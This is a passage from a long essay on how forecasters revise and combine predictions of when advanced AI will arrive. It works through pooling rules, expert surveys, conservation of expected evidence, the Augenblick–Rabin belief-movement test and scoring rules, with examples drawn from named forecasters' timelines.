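| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

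The last row subtracts the roughly 18-month shift the group reported in April. In November, the forecasters gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The group guessed Kokotajlo's earliest medians from the chance he had given of human-level AI by 2040, which was 30% at first and later 40%. His November 2020 forecast of 2030 was for "the point of no return", which might come before AGI, so some of the twenty-year drop in 2020 may reflect a change in what he was forecasting. In November 2023 he was forecasting a different event, the automation of 99% of remote jobs.

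Lifland has revised his forecast in response to both observations and the outputs of his own models. In July 2022 he moved it to 2050 because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. In December 2024 he moved it to 2032, partly because early versions of the group's model gave earlier dates than he had expected. He moved it later in July 2025, partly because of corrections to that model, and later again in November because of intermediate results from its replacement. As Garber described, a builder can learn from a model what his assumptions imply. But if he then adjusts the inputs because he believes the output, he counts the same assumptions again.

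Kokotajlo noticed a similar risk in his own thinking. In February 2025 he moved his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him. He said it had probably done so because events such as slowing gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had already shaped his intuitions. If so, the argument and the slowdown were partly the same evidence, and updating on each separately would count some of it twice.

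## Other people's forecasts as evidence: surveys, panels and laboratory staff

Kokotajlo could judge Lifland and Jurkovic's argument on its merits, but a forecaster often learns only that someone else says 60% where she says 30%, and has to decide how far to move without hearing the reasons. The orthodox Bayesian answer, as Pettigrew and Weisberg describe it in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, is to treat the reported opinion as evidence and conditionalise on it.

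Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive by the end of 2030, and her colleague says 60%. If she thinks he was twice as likely to say 60% if AC arrives by then as if it doesn't, her odds go from 3:7 to 6:7, which is 46%. But she has probably never considered how often he says 60% about things that don't happen. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Updating on the Credences of Others* that she would need a view in advance about every opinion that anyone she meets might hold.

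### Averaging and multiplying

Simpler rules use only the reported numbers. She can average the probabilities, or she can average the log-odds (the logarithms of p/(1 − p)), which means taking the square root of the product of the two odds. With p as her probability and q as her colleague's, she can also multiply the two odds. Easwaran and colleagues propose this as a rule of thumb and call it Upco, for "updating on the credences of others":

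$$P'(A)=\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}$$

| Rule | Reports of 30% and 60% | Two reports of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 45% | 70% |
| Average the log-odds | 44.5% | 70% |
| Multiply the odds, both starting from 50% | 39% | 84% |
| Multiply the odds, both starting from 20% | 72% | 96% |
| Treat the second report as data with a Bayes factor of 2 | 46% | 82% |

Upco agrees with Bayes' theorem if a report of q has a Bayes factor of q/(1 − q). A colleague's report of 70% then multiplies a forecaster's odds by 7/3 and raises her own 70% to 84%. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy, and they object to averaging because it can never produce a result above both reports. They seem right when the forecasters have separate reasons. If one has seen an unpublished test result and the other has studied the supply of chips, each has a reason the other lacks, so together they should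 be more confident than either was alone.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that multiplying two people's odds counts their shared prior twice, so unless that prior is 50%, the forecaster has to divide the product by the prior odds. If both people started at 20% and now say 30% and 60%, both have moved up, and the combined forecast is 72%. Without the correction, the 30% would be treated as evidence against the event.

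The error is worst for near dates, where everyone's probability is low. Suppose two forecasters start at 3% for AGI in 2027 and, for separate reasons, move to 5% and 30%. Upco gives 2% without the correction, which is lower than where they began, and 42% with it. But forecasters rarely publish their priors, and two people seldom start from the same one.

### Shared and separate information

Tammet and colleagues work out when each rule gives the right answer. Averaging probabilities is right if the two people assume different cases and only one of them applies. For example, she might say 30% assuming that data centres are delayed, and her colleague 60% assuming that they aren't. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, her answer is 45%. Averaging log-odds is right if both people are repeating the same evidence, such as the same METR post. Multiplying is right if their evidence is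 independent given the outcome.

According to *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026), Franz Dietrich and Christian List traced the choice between the last two rules to this difference between shared and private information. Suppose the forecasters at 30% and 60% both see new evidence with a Bayes factor of 4. They move to 63% and 86%. Averaging their log-odds then gives 76%, the same as combining the original forecasts first and applying the factor once. Multiplying their odds applies the factor twice and gives 91%, whereas applying it once would give 72%. If only one of them sees the evidence, multiplying odds correctly gives 72%, but averaging log-odds counts the evidence at half strength and gives 62% instead of the 76% it would give at full strength.

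Most forecasters share some but not all of their evidence. If two people started at 50%, are now both at 70%, and share half of their evidence, measured in log-odds, their combined forecast should be 78%. Researchers who combine forecasts get similar results by extremizing, which means multiplying the average log-odds by a factor above 1. A factor of 1.5 gives 78% in this example, and a factor of 2 is the same as multiplying the odds. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

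It can be hard to tell how much evidence two people share. Easwaran and colleagues use the example of two chicken-sexers, who can tell male chicks from female ones but can't explain how. Both look at the same chick, and one is 70% confident that it is male and the other 90%. They may be responding to different features of the chick, in which case the right combined confidence could be as high as 95%. Similarly, two forecasters who spend a week with the same new AI system may be responding to different features of it.

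Forecasts over several date ranges bring a further problem. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that when log-odds are averaged across more than two categories, the result depends on whether one merges categories before or after averaging. Suppose one forecaster gives 10%, 40% and 50% to early, middle and late arrival, and another gives 50%, 10% and 40%. Averaging log-odds across all three ranges gives "early or middle" 49%, but merging those two ranges first gives it 55%. Averaging probabilities gives 55% either way, but unlike averaging log-odds, it gives different results depending on whether one updates before or after averaging. With the factor of 4 above, updating first gives 74% and averaging first gives 77%.

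When forecasts are multiplied, the result depends even more on how the outcomes are divided into categories. Suppose two forecasters each give 30% to arrival before 2030. If they treat every other outcome as one category, Upco lowers the 30% to 16%. If they divide the other outcomes into seven ranges and give each 10%, Upco raises it to 56%. This is because Upco implicitly starts from a prior that gives every category equal probability, so the prior for arrival before 2030 falls from one in two to one in eight.

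Multiplying the odds has the advantage that the result doesn't depend on the order in which someone hears opinions. *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) gives the example of a reader at 40% who meets a columnist at 80%, and moves to 60% by averaging or to 73% by multiplying. If she averages and then meets a second columnist at 20%, she ends at 40%, but if she meets them in the opposite order she ends at 55%. Multiplying gives 40% in both orders. Critics also objected to Jeffrey's rule because its results can depend on order.

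The rule also works well for opinions about an unknown chance, like the success rate in Davidson's model. Pettigrew and Weisberg explain in *Updating on the evidence of others* that multiplying then adds the other person's evidence to one's own. If one person has seen 3 successes in 10 trials and another has seen 6 in 10 different trials, and both began with a flat prior, multiplying their whole distributions gives exactly what someone who saw 9 successes in 20 trials would believe. If two people watched the same trials, multiplying counts each trial twice.

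### An expert median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

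The institute asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year they would agree if they ever did. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that no majority agrees this century. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is about 2057 or 2058. This is approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Even so, comparing 2050 directly with an unconditional forecast introduces an error of several years.

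The question is also about agreement among panelists, who might recognise AGI late or argue about it for years. Such questions are easy to misreport. For instance, a person who expects 60% of panelists to pick some answer isn't giving that answer a 60% chance of being true. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error in how it treated a question of this kind.

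"Expert" covers several professions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, of whom 97 were research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. A forecaster who wants to know what people building AI think would need the answers by profession. But the economists may know more about what it takes to replace an occupation, and experts from different professions are less likely to all rely on the same reasons.

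### Movement without changed minds

The institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 to forecast AI's 2040 impact, so it could measure how far they had changed their minds. They used a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all respondents, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one level.

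A median forecast can move by many years without anyone changing their own forecast. Suppose 55 people on a forecasting site say 2045 and 45 say 2030, so the median is 2045. If 20 newcomers join and all say 2030, the median becomes 2030.

Metaculus forecasts call for caution because anyone can forecast on the site, and people join and leave. The site's average forecast of the time to AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. By July 2026 the median date for its "first general AI system" was October 2032, a little over six years away, so the wait was no longer shrinking nearly as fast. The median for "weakly general AI", which has easier criteria, was August 2028, so anyone who quotes a Metaculus date for AGI has to say which question it answers.

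AI Impacts asked AI researchers similar questions in 2022 and 2023. Between the two surveys, the forecast time until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people fell by about 30%, though part of the drop may come from differences in who answered. The wording of the question had a larger effect than the year between surveys. In 2023, the median forecast was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about jobs, although it is hard to see which jobs would remain if machines were better at every task. Someone who updates on the 2047 figure should also consider how she would have updated on 2116.

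The staff surveys behind the AI Futures Project's uplift forecast have a similar weakness. The uplift reported by Anthropic's employees rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the AI Futures Project notes that the earlier figure is the median for 30 people selected as the heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, while the later one is a geometric mean. Heavy users probably report more uplift than others, which would mean the true growth was even faster, but the switch from a median to a geometric mean could mean it was slower.

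### Laboratory researchers and trusted colleagues

The AI Futures Project gave a little weight to AI-company researchers' short forecasts because their absence would have counted the other way. Conservation of expected evidence shows how little that argument can establish. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to an AC by 2029, and would drop to 10% if nobody at the companies expected one by then. If he had thought such unanimity only 2% likely, then learning that somebody does expect it should raise his probability to just 40.6%:

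$$\frac{40\%-0.02\times 10\%}{0.98}\approx 40.6\%$$

If he had thought it 30% likely, the same news would take him to 53%. With thousands of employees at several companies, a figure near 2% seems closer. The group had better evidence than the mere existence of such forecasts, because it respected these researchers and they were repeating their forecasts with more conviction. That helps if they would probably have backed down had progress looked slow from inside, but less so if people who expect AI soon are the ones who join these companies and stay.

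Incentives weaken a report in the same way. A commenter on the forum copy of *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that company heads are usually far too optimistic about their own products, so their AGI dates are weak evidence. If a chief executive who needs investors would predict early AGI whether or not it was near, the prediction has a Bayes factor of 1. Insiders may also know about results that others haven't seen, so their reports could still be informative when they have nothing to sell. Laboratory leaders' forecasts are unusual. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings.

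In August 2026, Kokotajlo deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt by using a doubling time for uplift of 5 months instead of the 3.5 that the staff surveys suggested. He did this despite arguing that employees' exaggeration affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration is growing. With his other inputs, the longer doubling time puts an AC 21 months away instead of 15. If he would otherwise have used 3.5 months, his deference moved this method's date six months later.

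That may well have been an improvement, but it makes the three men's forecasts less useful as separate evidence. Kokotajlo had also used Greenblatt's private estimate when he judged the current uplift. A reader who later multiplies their odds, or is impressed by their agreement, counts Greenblatt's opinion more than once. One forecaster with short timelines said in a forum discussion that he tries to prevent such cascades by publishing figures close to what he would believe without deferring to others. When he defers fully, his distribution is a bit wider, with a later median but also more probability on very early dates.

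Informal reports of what "people" now think have the same problem. Wiblin said in July 2026 that his timelines had shortened by about a year since January, and that this was fairly typical of the people he reads. He and they share so much of their evidence that their similar revisions are closer to one observation than to many.

### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In the autumn of 2025, Greenblatt examined Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. He put the probability at around 6%. Anthropic hadn't published a probability, and its wording varied. Its blog post said "we expect", while its submission to the US government and the essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said only that such systems could arrive that soon. Greenblatt assumed Anthropic's probability was 50%. He knew of nobody at the company with timelines that short except Amodei and co-founder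 Jack Clark, so the official forecast didn't summarize what its employees believed.

Redwood Research interprets powerful AI as AI that can fully or almost fully automate AI R&D, most scientific work that people can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Greenblatt will consider the forecast clearly falsified.

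A failure would be modest evidence against Anthropic's view. Its probability was 50% on Anthropic's view and 94% on Greenblatt's, a Bayes factor of about 1.9. Someone who initially found the two views equally credible would end with 35% on Anthropic's. A success would instead favor Anthropic's view by a factor of more than 8, raising that person's credence in it from 50% to 89%. Greenblatt also concludes, without the arithmetic, that one miss shouldn't move people too far, but that Anthropic should admit it and revise.

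To get evidence sooner, he described what would have to happen in 2026 for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. By June, AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast and usually complete two-week tasks. He said in advance that if roughly this happened, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%, a Bayes factor of about 2.8, and bring his median for full AI R&D automation forward to around mid-2029. If 2026 went as he expected, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast by December, he would move his forecasts slightly later.

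Whether June matched the sketch depends on whose estimate one uses. Anthropic's employees had put their coding uplift at 4 in April, above the required figure. Greenblatt's estimate of the uplift to all AI R&D labour was still only 1.7 in August. The gap arises partly because coding is the part of the work that AI helps with most, but it also reflects how far Greenblatt trusts the employees' reports. Applying the test therefore requires a judgement about how far to trust Anthropic's staff, although the test was meant to settle whether to believe Anthropic.

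OpenAI's date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, is even harder to use. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the date as an internal goal. A company may set a goal that it expects to miss, so the date is weak evidence of the probability OpenAI assigns to meeting it.

### Ord's case for broad distributions

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks most people shouldn't pick a side between short and long timelines, because informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. A forecaster with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that any equally capable peer sees the matter more clearly than she does, even though either of two such peers will see it more clearly than the other about half the time. Many experts are also very uncertain themselves. Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting early dates, had an 80% interval for TED-AI that ran from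 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He suggests mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil as a reasonable approach. Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gives much later dates than the other two. Mixing the forecasts means averaging their probabilities, which suits Ord's argument if the three hold rival accounts of AI progress and nobody can tell which is right. Averaging would be the wrong rule if each forecaster had separate evidence about the same date, because combining that evidence should usually narrow the distribution.

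The three seem better described as rival accounts, since they have access to much the same facts and interpret them differently. Such disagreement can make the averaged distribution much wider. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from individuals' own uncertainty and about half from differences between experts. If that split held for arrival dates, the averaged distribution would have a standard deviation about 1.4 times a typical expert's.

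How broad the result is depends on who counts as a peer and how much weight each gets, and Ord's argument doesn't settle either. The weights should also change as dates pass, as they did in Davidson's forecast. If 2030 ends without an arrival, an expert who gave a 50% chance of arrival by then should lose weight relative to one who gave 10%.

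## Revisions that could have been predicted: Carlsmith's argument and a statistical test

Ord wants forecasters to take well-informed peers seriously. One such peer is the forecaster herself a year from now, who will have seen another year of AI progress. If she can already predict that she will consider early arrival more probable then, she has a reason to consider it more probable today.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this argument in 2023 about existential risk from AI, not about arrival dates. He noticed that many people became much more worried when a system like GPT-4 came out. That makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so fast, but he had expected it and still felt surprised. In 2021 he had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI systems by then at 65%. These figures imply a risk of only about 8% if such systems exist.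 But he expected to be far more worried than that if he actually faced machines that outperform people at science and strategy. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive by the end of 2030. She thinks it 70% likely that within a year an AI will complete month-long projects unaided. She expects to raise her forecast to 60% if that happens and lower it to 15% if it doesn't. The weighted average of those two forecasts is 46.5%, not 30%, so her four figures can't all be right. She could raise the 30% or decide that 60% would be an overreaction. Carlsmith thinks the current forecast is often the mistaken one, because people find it hard to take in something they know only in the abstract.

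### Conservation of expected evidence

Let A be a fixed event, such as an AC by the end of 2030. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the things the forecaster might observe, of which exactly one will happen. Then

$$\begin{aligned}P(A)&=\sum_i P(A \text{ and } E_i)\\&=\sum_i P(E_i)\,P(A\mid E_i)\end{aligned}$$

If she conditionalises, P(A | Eᵢ) is her probability after observing Eᵢ, so the second line is the average that conservation of expected evidence requires.

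Under conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster can give at most a 1/x chance that her probability will ever become x times as large. If the chance were any greater, her expected future probability would exceed today's, even if it fell to zero in every other case. For example, if she gives AGI by 2036 a 4.6% probability, Davidson's adjusted figure, she can give at most a 9.2% chance that she will ever reach 50%. If she later reaches 50% although AI improved about as she expected, one of the two probabilities was probably wrong.

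Carlsmith doesn't want anyone to defend an old number for this reason. He imagines someone who, when pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10⁵⁰ and then one in 10⁴⁰. The first number didn't mean much, so the change doesn't show that the person received evidence with a Bayes factor of ten billion. A forecaster who concludes that her 4.6% was careless should likewise move to whatever she now believes.

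### Forecasters who state no likelihoods

The proof assumes that the forecaster can list the possible observations and conditionalise on one of them, which AI forecasters usually can't. But the requirement doesn't depend on the list. In Jeffrey's radical probabilism, experience can change people's probabilities without making them certain of anything, as with the man who looked at the cloth. Brian Skyrms described an extreme case called black-box learning, in which a person knows only that she will end up with some new probability. Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* (2013) says that she might be expecting evidence she can't describe, or might just be about to think about the topic.

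She can then treat her own later probability, P′(A), as the evidence. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which he proposed in 1984, requires that

$$P\big(A\mid P'(A)=r\big)=r$$

If all she learned today was that she would say 60% next year, she should say 60% now. Spohn (2023) states the principle only for propositions about the world, not for propositions about the person's own beliefs. Averaging over the possible values of r gives

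$$P(A)=\sum_r P\big(P'(A)=r\big)\,r$$

which is conservation of expected evidence again, but without any likelihoods. The statistician Michael Goldstein had published a more general argument in 1983, which covers expectations of any quantity. A forecast of METR's time horizon at the end of 2027 should therefore also equal the forecaster's expectation of her later forecast, if she is reporting averages.

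Goldstein and van Fraassen both defended the requirement with betting arguments like the one for Jeffrey's rule. Huttegger adds an argument from accuracy. Suppose a forecaster thinks that if she later says 60%, the true chance will be 45%. By her present judgement, saying 60% would then have an expected squared error of 0.27, while saying 45% would have one of 0.2475. She would expect to do better by replacing every later figure with her present estimate given that figure. The replacement would make no difference only if her later figures already matched those estimates, as reflection requires.

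### Forgetting and expected bias

All of this assumes that she expects to form her later opinion well. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would distort his judgement, so he had no reason to adopt in advance the beliefs he would hold while listening. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes reflection as treating one's future selves as experts, and Ulysses didn't expect to be an expert while he listened. Van Fraassen (1995), replying to critics of the principle, notes that they mainly used cases like this. Memory loss is another common counterexample.

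Huttegger accepts that people in these cases needn't change their present beliefs. He treats a violation of reflection as a sign that something is wrong with how the person expects to revise, as there is in Ulysses' case. But someone who thinks she will revise rationally can't violate reflection without being inconsistent.

A timeline forecaster can be in the same position as Ulysses. If she is about to join an AI company and expects her colleagues to persuade her that AGI is near, whether or not it is, she shouldn't shorten her timelines in advance. Another forecaster may expect to forget the details of a report that convinced him AGI is far off, and to drift back to his earlier view.

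This exception is easy to abuse, because anyone can dismiss a foreseeable change of mind as bias. Carlsmith accepts it for someone with a fear of flying who knows he will overestimate the chance of a crash once he is on board. But Carlsmith generally trusts his own later self, who will have more data, whether that self is more worried or less. A forecaster who would treat a later shift towards 2045 as learning but one towards 2028 as hype is applying the exception only when it suits her.

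Conservation also doesn't determine whether a particular revision is right. Troffaes and Goldstein point out that the usual formalism doesn't require people's later judgements to match the conditional bets they accept today, so people can think further about evidence they already have. A forecaster who does so may arrive at a surprising forecast, as long as she didn't expect the revision to go one way on average.

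### Trends that a coherent forecaster can expect

Conservation of expected evidence holds for the probability of a fixed event, but not for a median date, which a coherent forecaster can expect to move later every year, or for a milestone whose definition changes between forecasts.

It also constrains only the average move, not the most likely one. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election is also 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will raise her probability to 100%. She still shouldn't raise it to 100% today, because there is a 1% chance that the newspaper will lower it to zero.

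A forecaster's likely next update can even be towards something she thinks improbable. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace of AI Impacts with the example of a boat on a river. You are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell you so. You will probably see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%, although you will probably survive. A forecaster might give full AI R&D automation a 10% chance of arriving in 2029 if investment holds up until then, and no chance otherwise. If she is 80% sure that investment will hold up, she expects her probability to rise from 8% to 10% and then most likely fall to zero.

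Some users of the forum LessWrong have argued that people whose probabilities rose slowly for years should notice the pattern and "just update all the way". The post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* responds with a model in which AI causes a catastrophe unless someone works out how to prevent it. Each month without a solution raises the risk slightly, and a well-proven solution would lower it sharply.

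To apply this to arrival dates, suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster thinks an AC will arrive by the end of 2031 unless progress stalls, and he gives a stall a 4% chance in each of the 20 quarters. His probability of an AC by then is 0.96 to the power 20, or 44%. After one quarter, that probability has a 96% chance of rising to 46% and a 4% chance of falling to zero, which averages 44%. After ten quarters without a stall, it has risen ten times in a row to 66%, and he gave that outcome a 66% chance in advance. It would still be a mistake for him to go to 100% because of the trend.

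The post accepts that people should sometimes make the full update at once. If someone thought that one specific obstacle was keeping AGI distant, and researchers removed it, he should shorten his timeline immediately rather than gradually over several years.

In reply, one reader suggested that a steady trend can also come from double counting, for instance when acquaintances announce one by one that the same result has convinced them. Someone who has double counted should move their forecast back rather than jump ahead. Another reader doubted that anyone can know what "all the way" means until the updates have stopped.

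A third said that his own median forecast had moved from about 2050 to 2030–2035, and that most of his substantial revisions had been towards earlier dates. He gave three main reasons. He had stopped relying on surveys and Metaculus and formed his own views. GPT-2 and then GPT-3 had continued a trend that he had thought 30% likely to stop. Minerva, a language model, had turned out to be good at mathematics, which was nearly the last thing he was waiting for.

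He gave the trend a 70% chance of continuing, so seeing it continue could multiply the probability of anything else by at most 1/0.7, or 1.43. If he gave a 30% chance to arrival by 2035, the trend continuing could have raised that to 43% at most. His other reasons must account for the rest of the revision, and his decision to rely on his own views wasn't a response to a new observation. Anyone who has repeatedly revised a forecast in one direction can run the same check by asking what would have moved them the other way and how likely they thought it was.

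### How often a forecast should move

Thomas Kwa argued in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that one-point revisions should be common. A probability that starts at 50% and moves up or down one point at a time takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is almost five steps a week. Kwa expected real evidence to arrive less evenly, but still thought an ideal market price would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

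A reader called Lawrence explained the general result. If a probability p eventually reaches 0 or 1, the squares of all its changes add up on average to p(1 − p). From 50% that is 0.25, and each one-point step contributes 0.0001, so the forecast takes 2,500 steps on average. From 20% the average is 1,600 steps, and from 1% it is 99. The average can mislead, because a forecast at 1% has an even chance of falling to zero on its first step. With ten-point steps, the average from 50% is only 25.

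Lawrence's counterexample resembles a simple arrival-date forecast. Suppose the event has a 50% chance of happening, spread evenly over the next ten years, and there is no other evidence. The forecast then falls by about a tenth of a percentage point in a typical week. It moves by more than a point only if the event happens, so half of such forecasters never move by a point in a single week.

Kwa replied that a well-informed forecaster is almost never in that position. He compared AI forecasts to the S&P 500, which often moves 1% in a week but moves 10% only a couple of times a decade. Another reader objected that conservation of expected evidence doesn't favour one-point steps over any other pattern. Lawrence and Kwa eventually agreed that some reasonable models imply frequent one-point moves and others don't. They also agreed that superforecasters make many small revisions, and that rounding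 these off makes their near-term forecasts worse. Neither recommends aiming for a one-point move every week.

Kwa seems right that small changes to forecasts of arrival dates should be common, since new systems and measurements come out every few weeks. But a forecaster who expects a few releases to resolve most of the uncertainty can coherently leave the forecast unchanged between them.

A forecaster can also revise too much. One reader said his probability of an AI catastrophe often changed by five points within one to three weeks. Starting from 50%, he should expect about 100 changes of that size before the question is settled, or ten a year if that takes ten years. He concluded he was updating too often.

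### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the same relationship into a statistical test. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. If a forecast goes from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

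$$(p'-p)^2-\big[p(1-p)-p'(1-p')\big]=(2p-1)(p-p')$$

Today p is known, and conservation makes the expected value of p − p′ zero, so the expected value of the right-hand side is zero too. Adding up the steps gives

$$E[\text{movement}]=E[\text{fall in } p(1-p)]$$

A forecaster estimates the probability that two fair coins will both land heads, and watches them tossed one at a time. She starts at 25%, so her initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, her estimate drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, her estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty.

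Positive excess movement means that a forecaster tends to drift back towards 50%. Augenblick and Rabin show that people who overreact to new evidence, or forget what they knew before, change their beliefs too much for the certainty they gain. People who underreact, or interpret new evidence to fit their old views, generally change their beliefs too little.

Their 2019 working paper applied the test to three sets of data.

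| Forecasts | Size of data set | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm that predicts baseball games during play | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Prices on the betting exchange Betfair during sports matches | 286,257 events | 1.05 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much on average. Random errors in reporting could explain this only if they were implausibly large. The tendency also persisted over time. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. The Betfair ratio fell to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades, so the market as a whole came close to the Bayesian standard.

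Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, later applied the test to people's expectations about their wages and found a much larger excess, with more than five times as much movement as uncertainty reduction.

A forecaster can pass the test and still forecast badly. Someone who ignores all news about AI until the result is known will pass, and so will someone who reacts perfectly to the wrong evidence. Moves that start at exactly 50% contribute zero to the test statistic.

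Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone forecasting AI timelines with both habits might update too much after a month of minor announcements and too little after a major release, and still have a ratio near 1.

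### Greenblatt's three forecasts

Greenblatt's probability of full AI R&D automation by the start of 2029 fell from 25% to 15% after the disappointments of 2025, then rose to 26% after the stronger models of early 2026.

| Revision | Movement | Fall in p(1 − p) | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 15% | 0.0100 | 0.0600 | −0.0500 |
| 15% to 26% | 0.0121 | −0.0649 | 0.0770 |
| Total | 0.0221 | −0.0049 | 0.0270 |

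He changed his mind twice and ended slightly less certain than he began, so his excess movement is positive. But a perfect Bayesian could easily produce the same series. If each move had an equally large and equally likely alternative in the opposite direction, the chance of both moves would be 25%. The chance can be as high as 51% if the only alternative to the fall is a jump to 100% and the only alternative to the rise is a fall to zero. A Bayesian at 25% would then have an 88% chance of falling to 15%, and from there a 58% chance of rising to 26%.

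Augenblick and Rabin give a general limit for a single forecast followed until the question is settled. For a forecast that starts at 25%, the total movement would have to exceed about 2.35 to reject Bayesian updating at the 5% level, which is more than a hundred times the movement Greenblatt has recorded so far. A single series can never be rejected as non-Bayesian for moving too little, because a Bayesian who expects a stall may rise in tiny steps all the way to 100%.

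A collection of forecasts could show more. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin use their main test only if the total movement is at least 3. About 136 series like Greenblatt's would reach that total, but they would have to be largely independent. Forecasts of the same milestone by 136 people wouldn't be independent, since one impressive model could move them all at once.

Forecasts on many separate questions that are settled within a year or two would be more useful. A question that starts at 25% should have an average movement of 0.1875 by the time it is settled, so 16 such questions would be expected to reach the minimum. Detecting a moderate bias takes many more questions. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, forecasters gave new evidence a weight of 1.2 instead of 1, and the test detected the bias 23% of the time with 30 series and 62% with 100.

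The forecasts would also have to be fairly free of noise. If a forecaster's answer varies by about five points with her mood, each revision adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to her expected excess movement. Over a year of monthly forecasts, that adds up to 0.06, about a third of the total movement that a forecast starting at 25% should have by the time the question is resolved.

Nobody appears to have published the results of this test for AI timelines. The longest personal records, those of Kokotajlo and Lifland, consist mostly of medians, which the test can't use. Mean arrival dates wouldn't be enough either, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, can be highly probable for some Bayesian unless we also know how uncertain the forecaster was. Forecasters would need to publish probabilities for the same milestone and deadlines at regular intervals,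 including when they haven't changed their minds. If they publish only after large revisions, the published forecasts will show too much movement even if every forecaster is a perfect Bayesian.

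## Checking revisions against results: AI 2027 and benchmark forecasts

A forecaster whose revisions pass such a test also has to compare her forecasts with results. She can start long before the milestone arrives by checking her predictions about benchmark scores, time horizons and company revenues, since those results will be known within months.

### Scoring a forecast before and after a revision

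A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. Let f be the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Two common rules are

$$\text{Brier score}=2(1-f)^2,\qquad \text{logarithmic score}=-\ln f$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.5 and a logarithmic score of 0.69 whatever happens. The worst possible Brier score is 2, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, so someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite score, which no later forecasts can offset.

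Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster gave a 60% chance that some AI model would score at least 85% by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. In August, after slow progress, she lowered this to 30%. The best score that year was 80.9%.

| | January forecast (60%) | August forecast (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to what happened | 40% | 70% |
| Brier score | 0.72 | 0.18 |
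| Logarithmic score | 0.92 | 0.36 |
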